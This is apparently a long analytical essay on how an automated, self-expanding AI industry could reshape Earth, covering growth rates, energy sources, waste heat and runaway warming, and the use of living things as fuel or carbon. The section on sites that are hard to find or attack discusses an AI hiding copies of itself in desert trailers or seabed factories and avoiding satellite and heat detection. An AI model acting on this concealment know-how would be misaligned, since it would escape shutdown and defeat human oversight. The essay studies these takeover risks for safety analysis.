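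Ellen explains the mechanism in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. A self-sufficient AI would consist of many hardware and code parts that wear out and need replacing. The replacements would vary, and some would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that helped more parts like them get built. These would become more common, much as successful genes do. Because machines and living things mostly need different conditions, the surroundings would drift away from what organisms can survive. The AI could not prevent this, since no control system can track all the physical side effects of its own parts. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons for this speed, such as machines' ability to reproduce their parts in days to months, but no calculation.

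Ellen's main example is temperature. Making chips requires more than 1,400 °C and computing works best in extreme cold, and either would kill a person. But a silicon furnace can operate inside an ordinary building because insulation keeps the heat in. The factory needs only a small hot space and the computer a small cold one, not a hot or cold planet. Ellen calls the example misleading because temperature and pressure can be controlled. The argument depends on countless other conditions that would not be controlled.

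Walls also make many of those conditions easy to control. A hall 200 metres long, 100 metres wide and 10 metres high holds about 240 tonnes of air. The atmosphere weighs about 5.1 × 10^15 tonnes, roughly 20 trillion times as much. An AI that wanted dry, salt-free air for its chips would do far better to treat the air in the hall than the whole atmosphere.

Selection is similarly biased towards parts that improve conditions mainly for themselves and their copies. If one kind of machine part made the whole atmosphere less corrosive, its rivals would benefit equally, so it would not become more common relative to them. This weakens the claim that machines would drift towards remaking the planet because a remade planet suits them.

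This objection doesn't apply to by-products, since machines could make the planet lethal without benefiting from it, as long as they were unharmed. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesising bacteria began to build up in the atmosphere, where it was poisonous to many other microbes. Selection favoured photosynthesis because it fed the bacteria, and the oxygen was waste. Machines could similarly change the Earth by multiplying for their own reasons and releasing substances that they tolerate but living things don't. The gas turbines near Memphis are a small example, since they emit nitrogen dioxide, which harms lungs but not processors.

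The main dispute is whether an AI could control such drift. In the comments on Ellen's longer post, *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one commenter argues that an AI that cared about people and had no rivals would notice the danger and choose safer conditions. It could protect its own code with error correction and keep its industry away from inhabited places. Ellen answers that error correction fixes flipped bits but not the side effects of mines and factories.

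*What if Alignment is not enough*, a summary of the theory, states the disputed premise that keeping an AI to its goals would take more control than any system can have, but leaves the proof to other work. A commenter on the summary objects that small errors need not add up, because engineers use backups and safety margins to cancel them. A defender of the theory replies that Boeing's inspections did not prevent a panel from blowing out of an airliner in flight, even after two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. The example shows that control can fail, but the premise requires failures to accumulate faster than an AI can correct them, and nobody has shown that this would happen in a planet-wide industry.

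A more persuasive reply in the same discussion is that people who damage the natural world they depend on eventually suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop. A self-sufficient machine industry would get no such warning. If a pollutant killed every tree, the industry's output might not fall. An AI could still monitor the trees, but it would have no reason to unless it cared about them.

Each argument is partly right about the physics. Machines share some needs with living things, including an Earth that keeps its oceans and a sky clear enough for solar panels. But organisms also need many things that machines don't, and an AI could do great damage to those without harming itself.

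### Places that are hard to find or attack

An AI that expected people to resist would also look for sites where they could not easily interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it might hide a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in a desert, so that the copy would keep running even if people shut down the internet and every computer they knew of. Later it might build self-replicating factories on shallow seafloors, powered by geothermal heat or fusing hydrogen from seawater.

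The trailer could hold a backup but not much more. Its 20 square metres of panels, at 40 watts per square metre, would supply an average of 800 watts, enough for about one H100. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to compress its code to run on less hardware, so this might be enough for it to survive. Satellites would easily see the 1-gigawatt site's 25 square kilometres of panels. Heat is also hard to hide, and Sandberg notes that even a very advanced civilisation might be detectable by the heat from its computers.

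The seabed is better for hiding something large. Water blocks infrared light, so a satellite can detect a warm factory there only if the factory warms the surface, and cold seawater carries heat away well. But salt water corrodes metal, pressure rises by about one atmosphere every 10 metres, and repairs are much harder than on land. Strong geothermal heat, a possible power source, occurs only in some places, and nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

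Tunnels protect equipment from attack but make it hard to remove heat. After a year, a tunnel wall kept 30 °C warmer than the surrounding rock passes only about 9 watts per square metre into the rock. Removing 1 gigawatt this way would take about 110 square kilometres of wall. A large underground site would therefore need pipes to carry its heat to the surface, where people could find and cut them.

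If people could not interfere with it, an AI would choose sites for their energy, cooling and materials, and would no longer have a reason to prefer a remote desert to an equally sunny farm.

### What attracts and repels machines in each environment

Data centres now tend to be built near cities because they need grid connections, roads and skilled workers. If robots took over the work, farmland would probably change the most. It is flat, open and often close to power lines, and it would lose the protection it now gets from feeding the people the machines depend on.

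| Environment | What attracts machines | What repels machines | If machines no longer needed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Strong sunlight, dry air, few people to interfere | Dust, hot days, little water, distance from the grid | More attractive, since distance from workers and suppliers matters less |
| Polar land | Cold, dry air and few people | Months without sunlight, moving ice, difficult transport | More attractive where wind or nuclear power is available |
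| Sea | Plentiful cold water, concealment on the seabed | Salt, storms, pressure, difficult repairs | More attractive if robots can do the repairs |
| Underground | Steady temperature, shelter from storms and attack | Cost of digging, slow loss of heat through rock | Less attractive once attack is no longer a threat |
| Farmland | Flat, sunny, already cleared, often near roads and power lines | Owners, land prices, people's need for food | Much more attractive |
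| Forest | Rivers for cooling, land that can be cleared for panels | Clearing, damp, fire, often steep ground | More attractive if open land runs short |
| City | Grid connections, skilled workers, spare parts | Land prices, regulations, neighbours | Less attractive for its workers, but still rich in refined metal |

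## How far a self-expanding industry could grow on Earth, and what its heat would do

If robots could do all the work that people now do in mines, factories and power stations, an AI could use the output of its industry to build more industry. A shortage of workers would no longer limit growth, but materials, energy and heat still would. No such industry exists, so estimates of its growth rate come from argument and calculation.

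### How industry could build more of itself

To expand on its own, an industry must be able to build not only its robots but also its mines, refineries, chip factories, machine tools and power stations. If it can replace whatever wears out and build a full copy of itself within a year, its doubling time is one year, and after ten years it is about 1,000 times as large. The part that takes longest to copy limits how fast the whole industry can grow. If the number of robots doubles every six months but power stations take four years to double, most of the robots soon stand idle for lack of power.

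Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, describe three stages of growth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the industry could copy itself about once a year with present physical technology. In the third, very small machines that assemble things atom by atom might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and how natural resources might limit it.

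The one-year figure has some support from economic data. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what equipment and buildings each holds. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. At that rate, output doubles about once a year. Doubling takes well under two years when he includes construction time, and close to two years if the economy burns no fossil fuel. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result.

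Today's economy grows far more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. An extra factory is of little use without people to staff it. Binder notes that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. If it reinvested only half and the rest went to people, it would double every 20 months.

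These figures apply to an economy that is already fully automated, and the transition to one takes longer. In Binder's model of that transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. His calculation also assumes an AI that can do any work people can do, and he says current systems are not close to that.

The estimate of days or weeks is much weaker. Davidson and Hadshar base it on experience curves, which track how costs fall as total production grows, and on how fast living things reproduce. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes, so physics allows very fast copying. But those bacteria live in warm water with their food already dissolved in it, while an industry would have to build things like power stations out of rock.

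### What would slow the growth

Robot production is growing, but far more slowly than it would in an industrial explosion. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. Production of humanoid robots has doubled every six months, but from a very low base, and factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, would currently cap production at about 500,000 a year. More reducer factories would raise the cap, but it takes time to fix each shortage of this kind.

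Ores set a more lasting limit. Binder argues that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. This is right for a tenfold increase in cost, which would raise mining to about 9 per cent of the total. A hundredfold increase would raise it to about half, and copper from ordinary rock takes a hundred times as much grinding as copper from ore. People have mined roughly 700 million tonnes of copper so far. Deposits, including those that geologists expect but haven't found, may hold another 5.6 billion, enough to double the total mined about three times. The industry could use aluminium in most of its cables, and iron, aluminium and silicon are far too common for their cost to rise this much. A shortage of copper would therefore force the industry to change its designs before it halted construction.

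Some steps take time however many robots are available. Concrete has to harden, and a new reactor or chip factory needs months of testing. Someone may also refuse permission, as Texas did when it paused new data centre connections, although a refusal would not hold back an AI that people could not stop. Binder expects that a ban would only move the industry to another country, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than the others. The Texas pause is consistent with bans either slowing the industry or only moving it, since it held up projects that had investors ready but applied only in one state.

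Missing skills are harder to judge, because tables of purchases don't record what chip engineers know. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones, but lorry drivers can't do a chip engineer's job. Even if they could, a twentyfold increase is only 4.3 doublings, which would take energy use from 20 to 400 terawatts. The industry would need to automate the remaining tasks to grow much more.

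### Energy sources by size and ease of access

An industry that doubles every year needs an energy supply that can grow with it. Fuels run out, while sunlight keeps coming but can't be used faster than it arrives. The table compares the two sources at today's energy use and at 1,200 terawatts, or 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

| Source | Size | Lasts at 20 terawatts | Lasts at 1,200 terawatts | Ease of access |
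|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 120,000 terawatts absorbed | As long as the Sun | As long as the Sun | Easy, but needs a lot of land |
| Coal, oil and gas reserves | 4 × 10^22 joules | 60 years | 1 year | Easy |
| Uranium in seawater | 3.6 × 10^26 joules | 570,000 years | 9,500 years | Very dilute; needs breeder reactors |
| Heat in the top 10 km of land | 5 × 10^26 joules | 800,000 years | 13,000 years | Easy only where hot rock is near the surface |
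| Uranium and thorium in the top kilometre of land | 4 × 10^29 joules | 600 million years | 10 million years | Needs mining of ordinary rock and breeder reactors |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.2 × 10^31 joules | 18 billion years | 300 million years | Easy to extract, but no fusion power station exists |

Fossil fuel is the easiest energy source to use and would be the first to run out. An industry that started at 20 terawatts, doubled every year and burned only fossil fuel would use up the reserves in about five and a half years. Gas, which many new data centres now burn on site, would run out sooner. An older inventory, *Magnitude of Energy Resources*, puts gas reserves at 5.9 × 10^21 joules, about nine years of present human energy use.

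Solar panels covering all the Earth's land could support about eight doublings from today's energy use, or about ten if they covered the sea as well. An average of about 185 watts of sunlight reaches each square metre of the surface, so panels with an efficiency of 20 per cent would deliver at most about 5,500 terawatts from all the land, and about 19,000 from land and sea together. Better panels might double or triple this output.

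How much energy uranium can supply depends on the reactor. Present reactors release only about 0.6 per cent of the energy in natural uranium, and at that rate the roughly 8 million tonnes in known deposits would supply 20 terawatts for about six years. A breeder reactor turns the rest of the uranium into usable fuel. According to Physics Today's *Long term energy solutions*, a breeder gets about 100 times as much energy from each pound, so its operator could afford uranium at 100 times the price, including uranium from seawater.

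Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is the largest store of fuel. About one in every 6,500 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Fuel*. Planet Forward's *Is There a Practical Form of Nuclear Fusion?* estimates that the oceans hold 4.6 × 10^13 tonnes, with 2.5 × 10^17 joules in each tonne. Most present fusion designs also need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that the plant would have to make from lithium. Fusing deuterium alone would avoid the need for tritium but is considerably harder.

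Geothermal heat could supply less power than its total amount suggests, because most of it moves slowly. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the average flow through the Earth's surface as 0.05 watts per square metre, or about 26 terawatts in total, though more recent estimates are nearer 47 terawatts. To get more than this, an industry would have to cool the rock. Because rock conducts heat poorly, the industry would have to drill a new well each time it cooled the rock around an old one.

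### Why ordinary rock is rich in matter and poor in usable energy

Ordinary rock is hard to exhaust as a building material. A cubic kilometre of it weighs about 2.7 billion tonnes and, at the average concentrations in the Earth's crust, contains about 750 million tonnes of silicon, 215 million of aluminium and 135 million of iron.

Rock is nearly useless as fuel because most of its elements have already combined with oxygen. Extracting metal from it means reversing that reaction, which takes energy. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 million joules, while burning a kilogram of coal releases about 30 million. Fusion doesn't help either, because most elements will not fuse outside the interior of a star, according to the Department of Energy.

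Rock does contain traces of nuclear fuel. A tonne has about 3 grams of uranium and 10 grams of thorium, and splitting all the atoms in a gram of either releases about 8 × 10^10 joules. That gives

13 grams × 8 × 10^10 joules per gram ≈ 1.0 × 10^12 joules

per tonne, as much as 35 tonnes of coal. Present reactors can use so little of it that the same tonne of rock is worth only about a twentieth of a tonne of coal. *Burning the Rocks?*, on a website that promotes thorium reactors, finds a similar contrast. It calculates that the thorium in a cubic metre of average crust is worth 50 to 77 cubic metres of anthracite in a suitable reactor, but that the uranium in an ordinary reactor is worth only a seventeenth of a cubic metre.

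In 1960, Scientific American's *Breeder Reactors* suggested that breeders would make it feasible to "burn the rocks". Only a few large breeders have run, and none on fuel from ordinary rock. Without breeders, an AI would mine granite only for material, after it had used up the richer ores. If it mastered them, it would also have a reason to mine granite for energy.

### From 20 terawatts to the Earth's share of sunlight

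One per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present human energy use. If energy use grows in step with the industry, reaching that level from present use would take about six doublings. Matching all the absorbed sunlight would take 6,000-fold growth, or about 12.6 doublings. An automated industry that began on its own with 0.02 terawatts, a thousandth of human use, would need ten more doublings in each case.

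Most of the growth comes at the end. If the industry doubles every year until its heat output equals the sunlight Earth absorbs, it releases half that much heat one year before that point, and about 1 per cent six or seven years before. Someone who judged the danger from the temperature alone would have very little warning.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre on average. Heat equal to 1 per cent of that would add about 2.4 watts per square metre. In climate models, each extra watt per square metre eventually causes roughly 0.8 °C of warming, so this heat would warm the planet by about 2 °C. The warming is this large because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and because melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Human waste heat now adds only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

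Freitas reached a similar limit when he estimated how many microscopic robots the Earth could hold. He took 1,000 terawatts as a fairly generous limit on their heat. At 10 kilowatts per kilogram, this allows only about 100 million tonnes of working robots, roughly a twentieth of the mass of steel that the world makes in a year. He reports speculation among climatologists that about 2,000 terawatts might melt the polar ice caps. If machines that small and powerful ever exist, their heat will limit their total mass long before a shortage of material does.

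Heat equal to all the absorbed sunlight would be far more serious. The Earth's radiating temperature is the temperature at which a perfectly black surface would give off as much heat as the planet sends to space. It follows from

T = (F / σ)^(1/4)

where F is the outgoing heat in watts per square metre and σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. With F at 238, T is about 255 kelvin, or -18 °C. Doubling F to 476 multiplies T by 2^(1/4), or 1.19, which gives about 303 kelvin, or 30 °C. The surface is hotter than this because greenhouse gases trap heat, and is already 33 °C warmer than the radiating temperature today. A planet with oceans could not in fact settle at 303 kelvin, because its air would become too moist to let that much heat out.

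The oceans would delay the warming, but not for long. An industry running at 12,000 terawatts would release 3.8 × 10^23 joules in a year, enough to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by about 2.6 °C if none of the heat escaped. At 120,000 terawatts, the same water could warm by 26 °C in a year.

### Why clean power can still heat the planet

An energy source can warm the Earth even if it emits no carbon dioxide. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and nearly all of it becomes heat. A typical nuclear power station turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each joule of electricity it produces adds about three joules of heat to the Earth, including the joule of electricity itself, which becomes heat when it is used. Power beamed from satellites also adds heat, because it starts as sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

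Solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway, so they mainly move heat to wherever someone uses the electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10 per cent of the light and turns 20 per cent into electricity. On bright sand that reflects 35 per cent, it absorbs an extra 25 per cent of the light, which adds 1.25 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. On farmland that reflects 20 per cent, it adds 0.5 joules. On the open sea, which reflects only about 6 per cent, it slightly reduces the heat absorbed. These figures ignore the reflected light that air and clouds would have absorbed, so the true differences are somewhat smaller. An AI that chose deserts for their strong sunlight would therefore cause more warming per panel than one that used farmland or the sea.

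Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much such heating a fast-growing civilisation would cause. They find that solar panels that reflect nothing would add heat equal to at most about 30 per cent of the power they collect, since the Earth reflects about 30 per cent of its sunlight. This estimate leaves out the losses in real panels and treats the Earth as one surface, although clouds reflect most of that 30 per cent before it could reach a panel on the ground.

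For fission, fusion and fossil fuels, they assume that all the energy used becomes extra heat, and calculate the warming ΔT from

ΔT / T_0 = (1 + Q / F)^(1/4) − 1

where T_0 is the present surface temperature, 288 kelvin, Q is the waste heat per square metre and F is the absorbed sunlight per square metre. They use two danger levels. At 6 °C, according to ecological models they cite, so many species that depend on one another may die that biodiversity collapses worldwide. At 42 °C, so much water vapour might reach the upper atmosphere that the planet slowly loses its water to space.

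Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year, waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of when the growth began. For humanity, they date that beginning to about 1800, and they put average growth since then at about 2 per cent a year. More efficient machines can't easily prevent this outcome, because the growth is exponential. Cutting waste heat to a tenth delays any given temperature by the time energy use takes to double 3.3 times, which is about 230 years at 1 per cent a year but little more than three years if the industry doubles annually.

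Balbi and Lingam's formula probably understates the warming. For heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, it gives 0.7 °C rather than 2 °C, because it leaves out the further warming caused by extra water vapour and melting ice. By the formula, 6 °C of warming takes about 10,300 terawatts, but with those effects included, at 0.8 °C per watt per square metre, it takes only about 3,800. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their temperatures are likely to be too low and their times too long. Their higher danger level is less certain, since in some climate simulations the upper atmosphere stays too cold and dry for the water to escape.

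They see three broad outcomes for such a civilisation: it keeps growing and dies out, stops growing, or moves its industry into space. It could also block some sunlight with reflective haze or shades in orbit. Freitas rejects sunshades partly because they would devastate photosynthesis, but that would not deter an AI indifferent to plants. To keep the planet at its present temperature, the AI would have to reduce absorbed sunlight by about as much as its machines added in heat. If the machines released as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the sun, the AI would have to block virtually all sunlight, leaving the surface dark.

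### Would an AI boil the oceans?

Some writers on AI risk claim that an AI's industry could boil the oceans. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water. Heating a kilogram from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million, so the total is

1.4 × 10^21 kilograms × 2.66 × 10^6 joules per kilogram ≈ 3.7 × 10^27 joules

Boiling the sea away would take as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 970 years, even if none of the heat escaped. But a warmer Earth sends more heat to space, so sunlight at its present strength could continue forever without boiling the sea. To boil it, an AI would need another energy source or a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the planet absorbs heat faster than it can lose it.

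Fuel would not limit the industry's growth. The deuterium in the oceans holds about 3,000 times the energy needed to boil them, while the world's fossil fuel reserves hold about 1/90,000 of the energy needed to do so.

A runaway greenhouse could cause much of the warming instead. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) distinguish it from the ordinary effect of water vapour, which makes warming worse but leaves it limited. Normally, a warmer surface gives off more heat until the planet is back in balance. But moist air can send only so much heat to space. Once the planet reaches that limit, the surface can keep warming without any more heat escaping, and the sea continues to evaporate. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) puts the limit at about 282 watts per square metre for air saturated with water vapour. The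 Earth now sends out about 238, so the gap is 44 watts per square metre, or about 22,000 terawatts over the whole planet.

The actual threshold for a runaway greenhouse depends on how the climate changes as it warms. Dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape, which delays the runaway, but melting ice darkens the Earth, so it absorbs more sunlight and the runaway comes sooner. Using a three-dimensional climate model that includes both effects, Leconte and colleagues find that the runaway begins when incoming sunlight reaches 375 watts per square metre, 10 per cent above today's 341. Both figures include sunlight that the Earth reflects. If machine heat acts like absorbed sunlight, the equivalent rise is 10 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is about 24 watts per square metre, or 12,000 terawatts over the whole planet.

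Other models give different figures for the rise. Kane and Miles (2026), in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, use a cautious 6 per cent, from simpler models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. *Inner Edge of Habitable Zones for Earth-sized Planets* (2019) finds about 30 per cent for a planet with plenty of water. All these models were built to study brighter sunlight, not heat from machines. Kane and Miles do add a planet's internal heat to the heat from its star, but that internal heat comes from tides, as the star's gravity flexes the planet.

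| Level reached | Machine heat in terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Years if it doubles every year | Years if it doubles every two years | Years at 2% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 °C of warming | 1,200 | 5.9 | 6 | 12 | 210 |
| About 6 °C of warming | 3,800 | 7.6 | 8 | 15 | 270 |
| Runaway, if 6% more sunlight is enough | 7,200 | 8.5 | 8 | 17 | 300 |
| Runaway, if it takes 10% | 12,000 | 9.2 | 9 | 18 | 320 |
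| Runaway, if it takes 30% | 36,000 | 10.8 | 11 | 22 | 380 |
| Heat equal to all absorbed sunlight | 120,000 | 12.6 | 13 | 25 | 440 |

These years cover only the industry's growth. The climate needs decades or longer to warm fully, and a runaway greenhouse would take far longer to evaporate the oceans. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, simulated the process on an ocean planet without carbon dioxide. The surface took more than a century to warm by about 80 °C, and by then the water that had evaporated equalled only about 0.5% of the Earth's oceans. The planet was gaining about 12 watts per square metre more than it lost, and at that rate the oceans would take about 19,000 years to evaporate. With much stronger sunlight, the imbalance reached about 80 watts per square metre, which would shorten the time to about 2,900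 years.

A runaway would also be hard to stop. In the same simulations, it began at 400 watts of incoming sunlight per square metre, but once the planet was hot, reducing the sunlight to 375 didn't cool it, while reducing it to 350 did. Shutting down the machines early enough might therefore save most of the water, though nearly all life would already be dead.

An AI would have little reason to boil the oceans. It would lose the cold water that cools its machines, and if all the water evaporated, the steam's pressure would reach 273 times today's atmospheric pressure. If it planned even a few decades ahead, it would probably limit its heat, block some sunlight or move its industry elsewhere before the outdoors became too hot for equipment. That would keep the oceans from boiling, but the Earth might still become too hot for people, crops and most animals, which tolerate less heat than machines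 do.

### Which land, sea and air would change first

The order depends mainly on where the industry gets its energy. A solar-powered industry would change the land first. Twenty terawatts of solar power takes about 500,000 square kilometres of panels, or a million with gaps between the rows, which is roughly the area of Egypt. After about three doublings, the panels would cover an area the size of the Sahara. Before the fifth doubling, they would cover as much land as the Sahara and all the world's cropland together, and at 1,200 terawatts, about 40 per cent of all land. The industry would use most of this land directly while the added heat was still modest.

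An industry that ran on fission or fusion would need much less land, but it would have to get rid of its heat. That heat would soon exceed what rivers could absorb. The world's rivers carry about 1.2 million cubic metres of water a second, and warming it all by 5 °C would remove only about 25 terawatts. The industry would therefore move to the coast and use the sea as a coolant, or release its heat into the air. The warmer water would kill fish and coral as a side effect. The rest of the world would warm too, including forests the industry had not touched.

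Before either of these, an AI in a hurry would probably burn fossil fuel, because turbines and gas fields already exist. The air near the turbines would change first, as it has near Memphis. Burning all present reserves would release more than 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would warm the Earth by roughly another 1.5 °C, far more than the heat from the fires would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, regards industrial by-products as the main danger to the places where people live.

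| Energy use | Direct use | By-products |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 160 terawatts | Gas fields, the richest ore bodies, rivers for cooling, deserts for panels | Polluted air near turbines, carbon dioxide, warm rivers, mine waste |
| 160 to 1,200 terawatts | Farmland and grassland for panels, coastal water for cooling, poorer ores | Up to about 2 °C of warming from machine heat, dying reefs, melting ice |
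| 1,200 to 12,000 terawatts | Most remaining open land and parts of the sea surface if solar, or seawater and ordinary rock for nuclear fuel | Heat that kills many plants and animals wherever they live, rising seas |
| Above 12,000 terawatts | Sea and air as a place to put heat, for as long as machines can still use them | A possible runaway greenhouse |

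## Living things as fuel, as material and as occupants of land

Eliezer Yudkowsky said that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, uses the line to explain why an AI indifferent to people would still destroy them. The idea dates back to at least 1999, when Brown (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, doubted that a superintelligence would worry about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) replied in the same mailing-list discussion that if the machine were even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could end up dead unless its makers had made sure it was ethical.

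An AI could want to burn living things for fuel, build with their carbon, or clear them off the land they occupy. The economist Caplan quotes Yudkowsky as calling leaving people alive an opportunity cost, which covers the land people occupy as well as their atoms. The land is worth far more to the AI than the bodies on it, and each of the three motives puts different living things at risk.

### Living things as fuel

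Most writers take their figures from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He put the biomass on land at about 10 kilograms per square metre and its recoverable energy at about 10^7 joules per kilogram, which gives 10^8 joules per square metre. Sunlight delivers at most about 10^7 joules to the same area in an eight-hour day. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite both numbers to support their view that the biosphere would yield a net gain. In 2023 Soares repeated the ratio as about ten to one, but warned that he was working from memory and had not done the calculation for years.

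The ratio is roughly right, but it is easy to misread, because it compares a stock that an AI can burn once with a supply that arrives every day. A newer census makes the comparison more exact. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies and found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, 470 billion of it on land. Dry biomass weighs about twice as much as its carbon, and dry wood releases about 19 million joules per kilogram, so the total is

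5.5 × 10^14 kilograms of carbon × 2 × 1.9 × 10^7 joules per kilogram ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 joules

The Earth absorbs that much sunlight in two days. The census could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 either way, which gives a range of about one to three and a half days. Freitas's total, 10^23 joules, is five times as high because he started from twice as much carbon and applied the energy content of dry wood to a mass that included water.

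His figure for a square metre of land holds up better against the newer census, which gives about 6.3 kilograms of dry matter containing 1.2 × 10^8 joules, or about as much energy as sunlight brings to the ground there in a week. The equivalent for the whole planet is only two days, mainly because the sea covers most of the Earth and holds only about 1 per cent of the biomass. A power station that turned a third of the energy in that dry matter into electricity would produce 4 × 10^7 joules once, while a solar panel on the same square metre would produce as much in 12 days and keep working for decades.

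Living plants are also poor solar collectors. Freitas estimates that photosynthesis stores energy at a rate of about 140 terawatts, roughly 0.1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, and about half of this storage happens in the sea. Solar panels covering all the land could deliver up to 5,500 terawatts. An AI seeking a lasting supply of energy would therefore do better to replace a forest with panels than to harvest it.

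| Living things | Carbon, billion tonnes | Energy if burned, joules | Time in which the Earth absorbs as much sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 40 hours |
| Bacteria and archaea | 77 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 7 hours |
| Fungi | 12 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1 hour |
| All animals | 2 | 7.6 × 10^19 | 11 minutes |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 32 seconds |
| People | 0.06 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 19 seconds |
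| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 2 seconds |

Most of the fuel in living things is wood. *The Woody Planet* puts the trunks and stems of trees at almost 60 per cent of all biomass. Microbes deep underground are the next largest store, with about 75 billion tonnes of carbon, but extracting them would take more energy than they contain. If they were spread through the top kilometre of the crust, the microbes in each tonne of rock would contain only about 2,000 joules, and grinding that tonne would take 54 million joules.

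A human body contains about 290 million joules (80 kilowatt-hours) of energy, worth about $8 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. People also run, hide and fight back, so an AI looking for fuel would have little reason to start with them.

Wood would be most useful to an AI early in its industrial growth. If its industry started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, burning every living thing would power it for about seven months after fossil fuel ran out, not counting the energy spent on felling and hauling. Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, agrees that an AI could harvest the biosphere to develop slightly faster, but calls the gain a rounding error compared with the damage rapid industrial growth would do to the places people live. This estimate supports his view for an established industry. An AI racing a rival might still want the extra seven months, which would put forests near its power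 stations at risk.

### Living things as a source of carbon

By weight, a human body is about 61 per cent oxygen, 23 per cent carbon and 10 per cent hydrogen. Oxygen and hydrogen are easier to get from seawater. Silicon makes up only 0.03 per cent of a body, and aluminium is scarcer still, so an industry that built with the materials used in present data centres would have almost no use for human bodies as raw material. Carbon, however, is far more concentrated in living matter, which contains about 230 kilograms of it per tonne, than in ordinary rock, which contains about 320 grams. That difference could matter a great deal to an AI that built with plastics, carbon fibre or the diamond-like materials that designers of very small machines favour.

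Even so, living things contain very little of the world's carbon. In the table, the figure for living things comes from Bar-On and colleagues, and the figures for coal, oil, the ocean and rock come from Freitas. His figure for the air, 520 billion tonnes, was too low even in 2000, so the table's figure is based on the present concentration of carbon dioxide.

| Where the carbon is | Billion tonnes | Multiple of living carbon | Can it also serve as fuel? |
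|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 550 | 1 | Yes |
| Air | About 900 | 1.6 | No, it has already burned |
| Oil | 100 to 300 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Coal | 10,000 to 20,000 | 18 to 36 | Yes |
| Dissolved in the ocean | 38,000 | 70 | No |
| Carbonates in rock | About 10,000,000 | 18,000 | No |

Living things hold about 1 per cent of the carbon outside rock, and about one part in 18,000 when rock is included. The air alone contains 15,000 times as much carbon as all the people on Earth.

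Biomass could still be convenient because it supplies energy as well as carbon. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram of carbon, and burning the wood that contains a kilogram of carbon releases 38 million. But an AI can't build with the same carbon it burns. Freitas uses a figure of 100 million joules per kilogram of product for the methods he considers likely. At that rate, each kilogram of product takes about 2 kilograms of dry wood for its carbon and 5 more for fuel, so nearly three-quarters of the carbon would end up in the air. Freitas himself wrote that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert everything.

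Coal, like living things, can serve as fuel and raw material. There is far more of it, and an industry with mines and railways can already reach it. Living things would be easier for a tiny machine with no mine to use, because they are at the surface, surrounded by oxygen.

### Machines that eat living things

The engineer K. Eric Drexler warned in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that microscopic self-copying machines might outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Others called this the "gray goo" problem. Freitas called it ecophagy, the eating of an ecosystem, and tried to calculate how fast it could happen.

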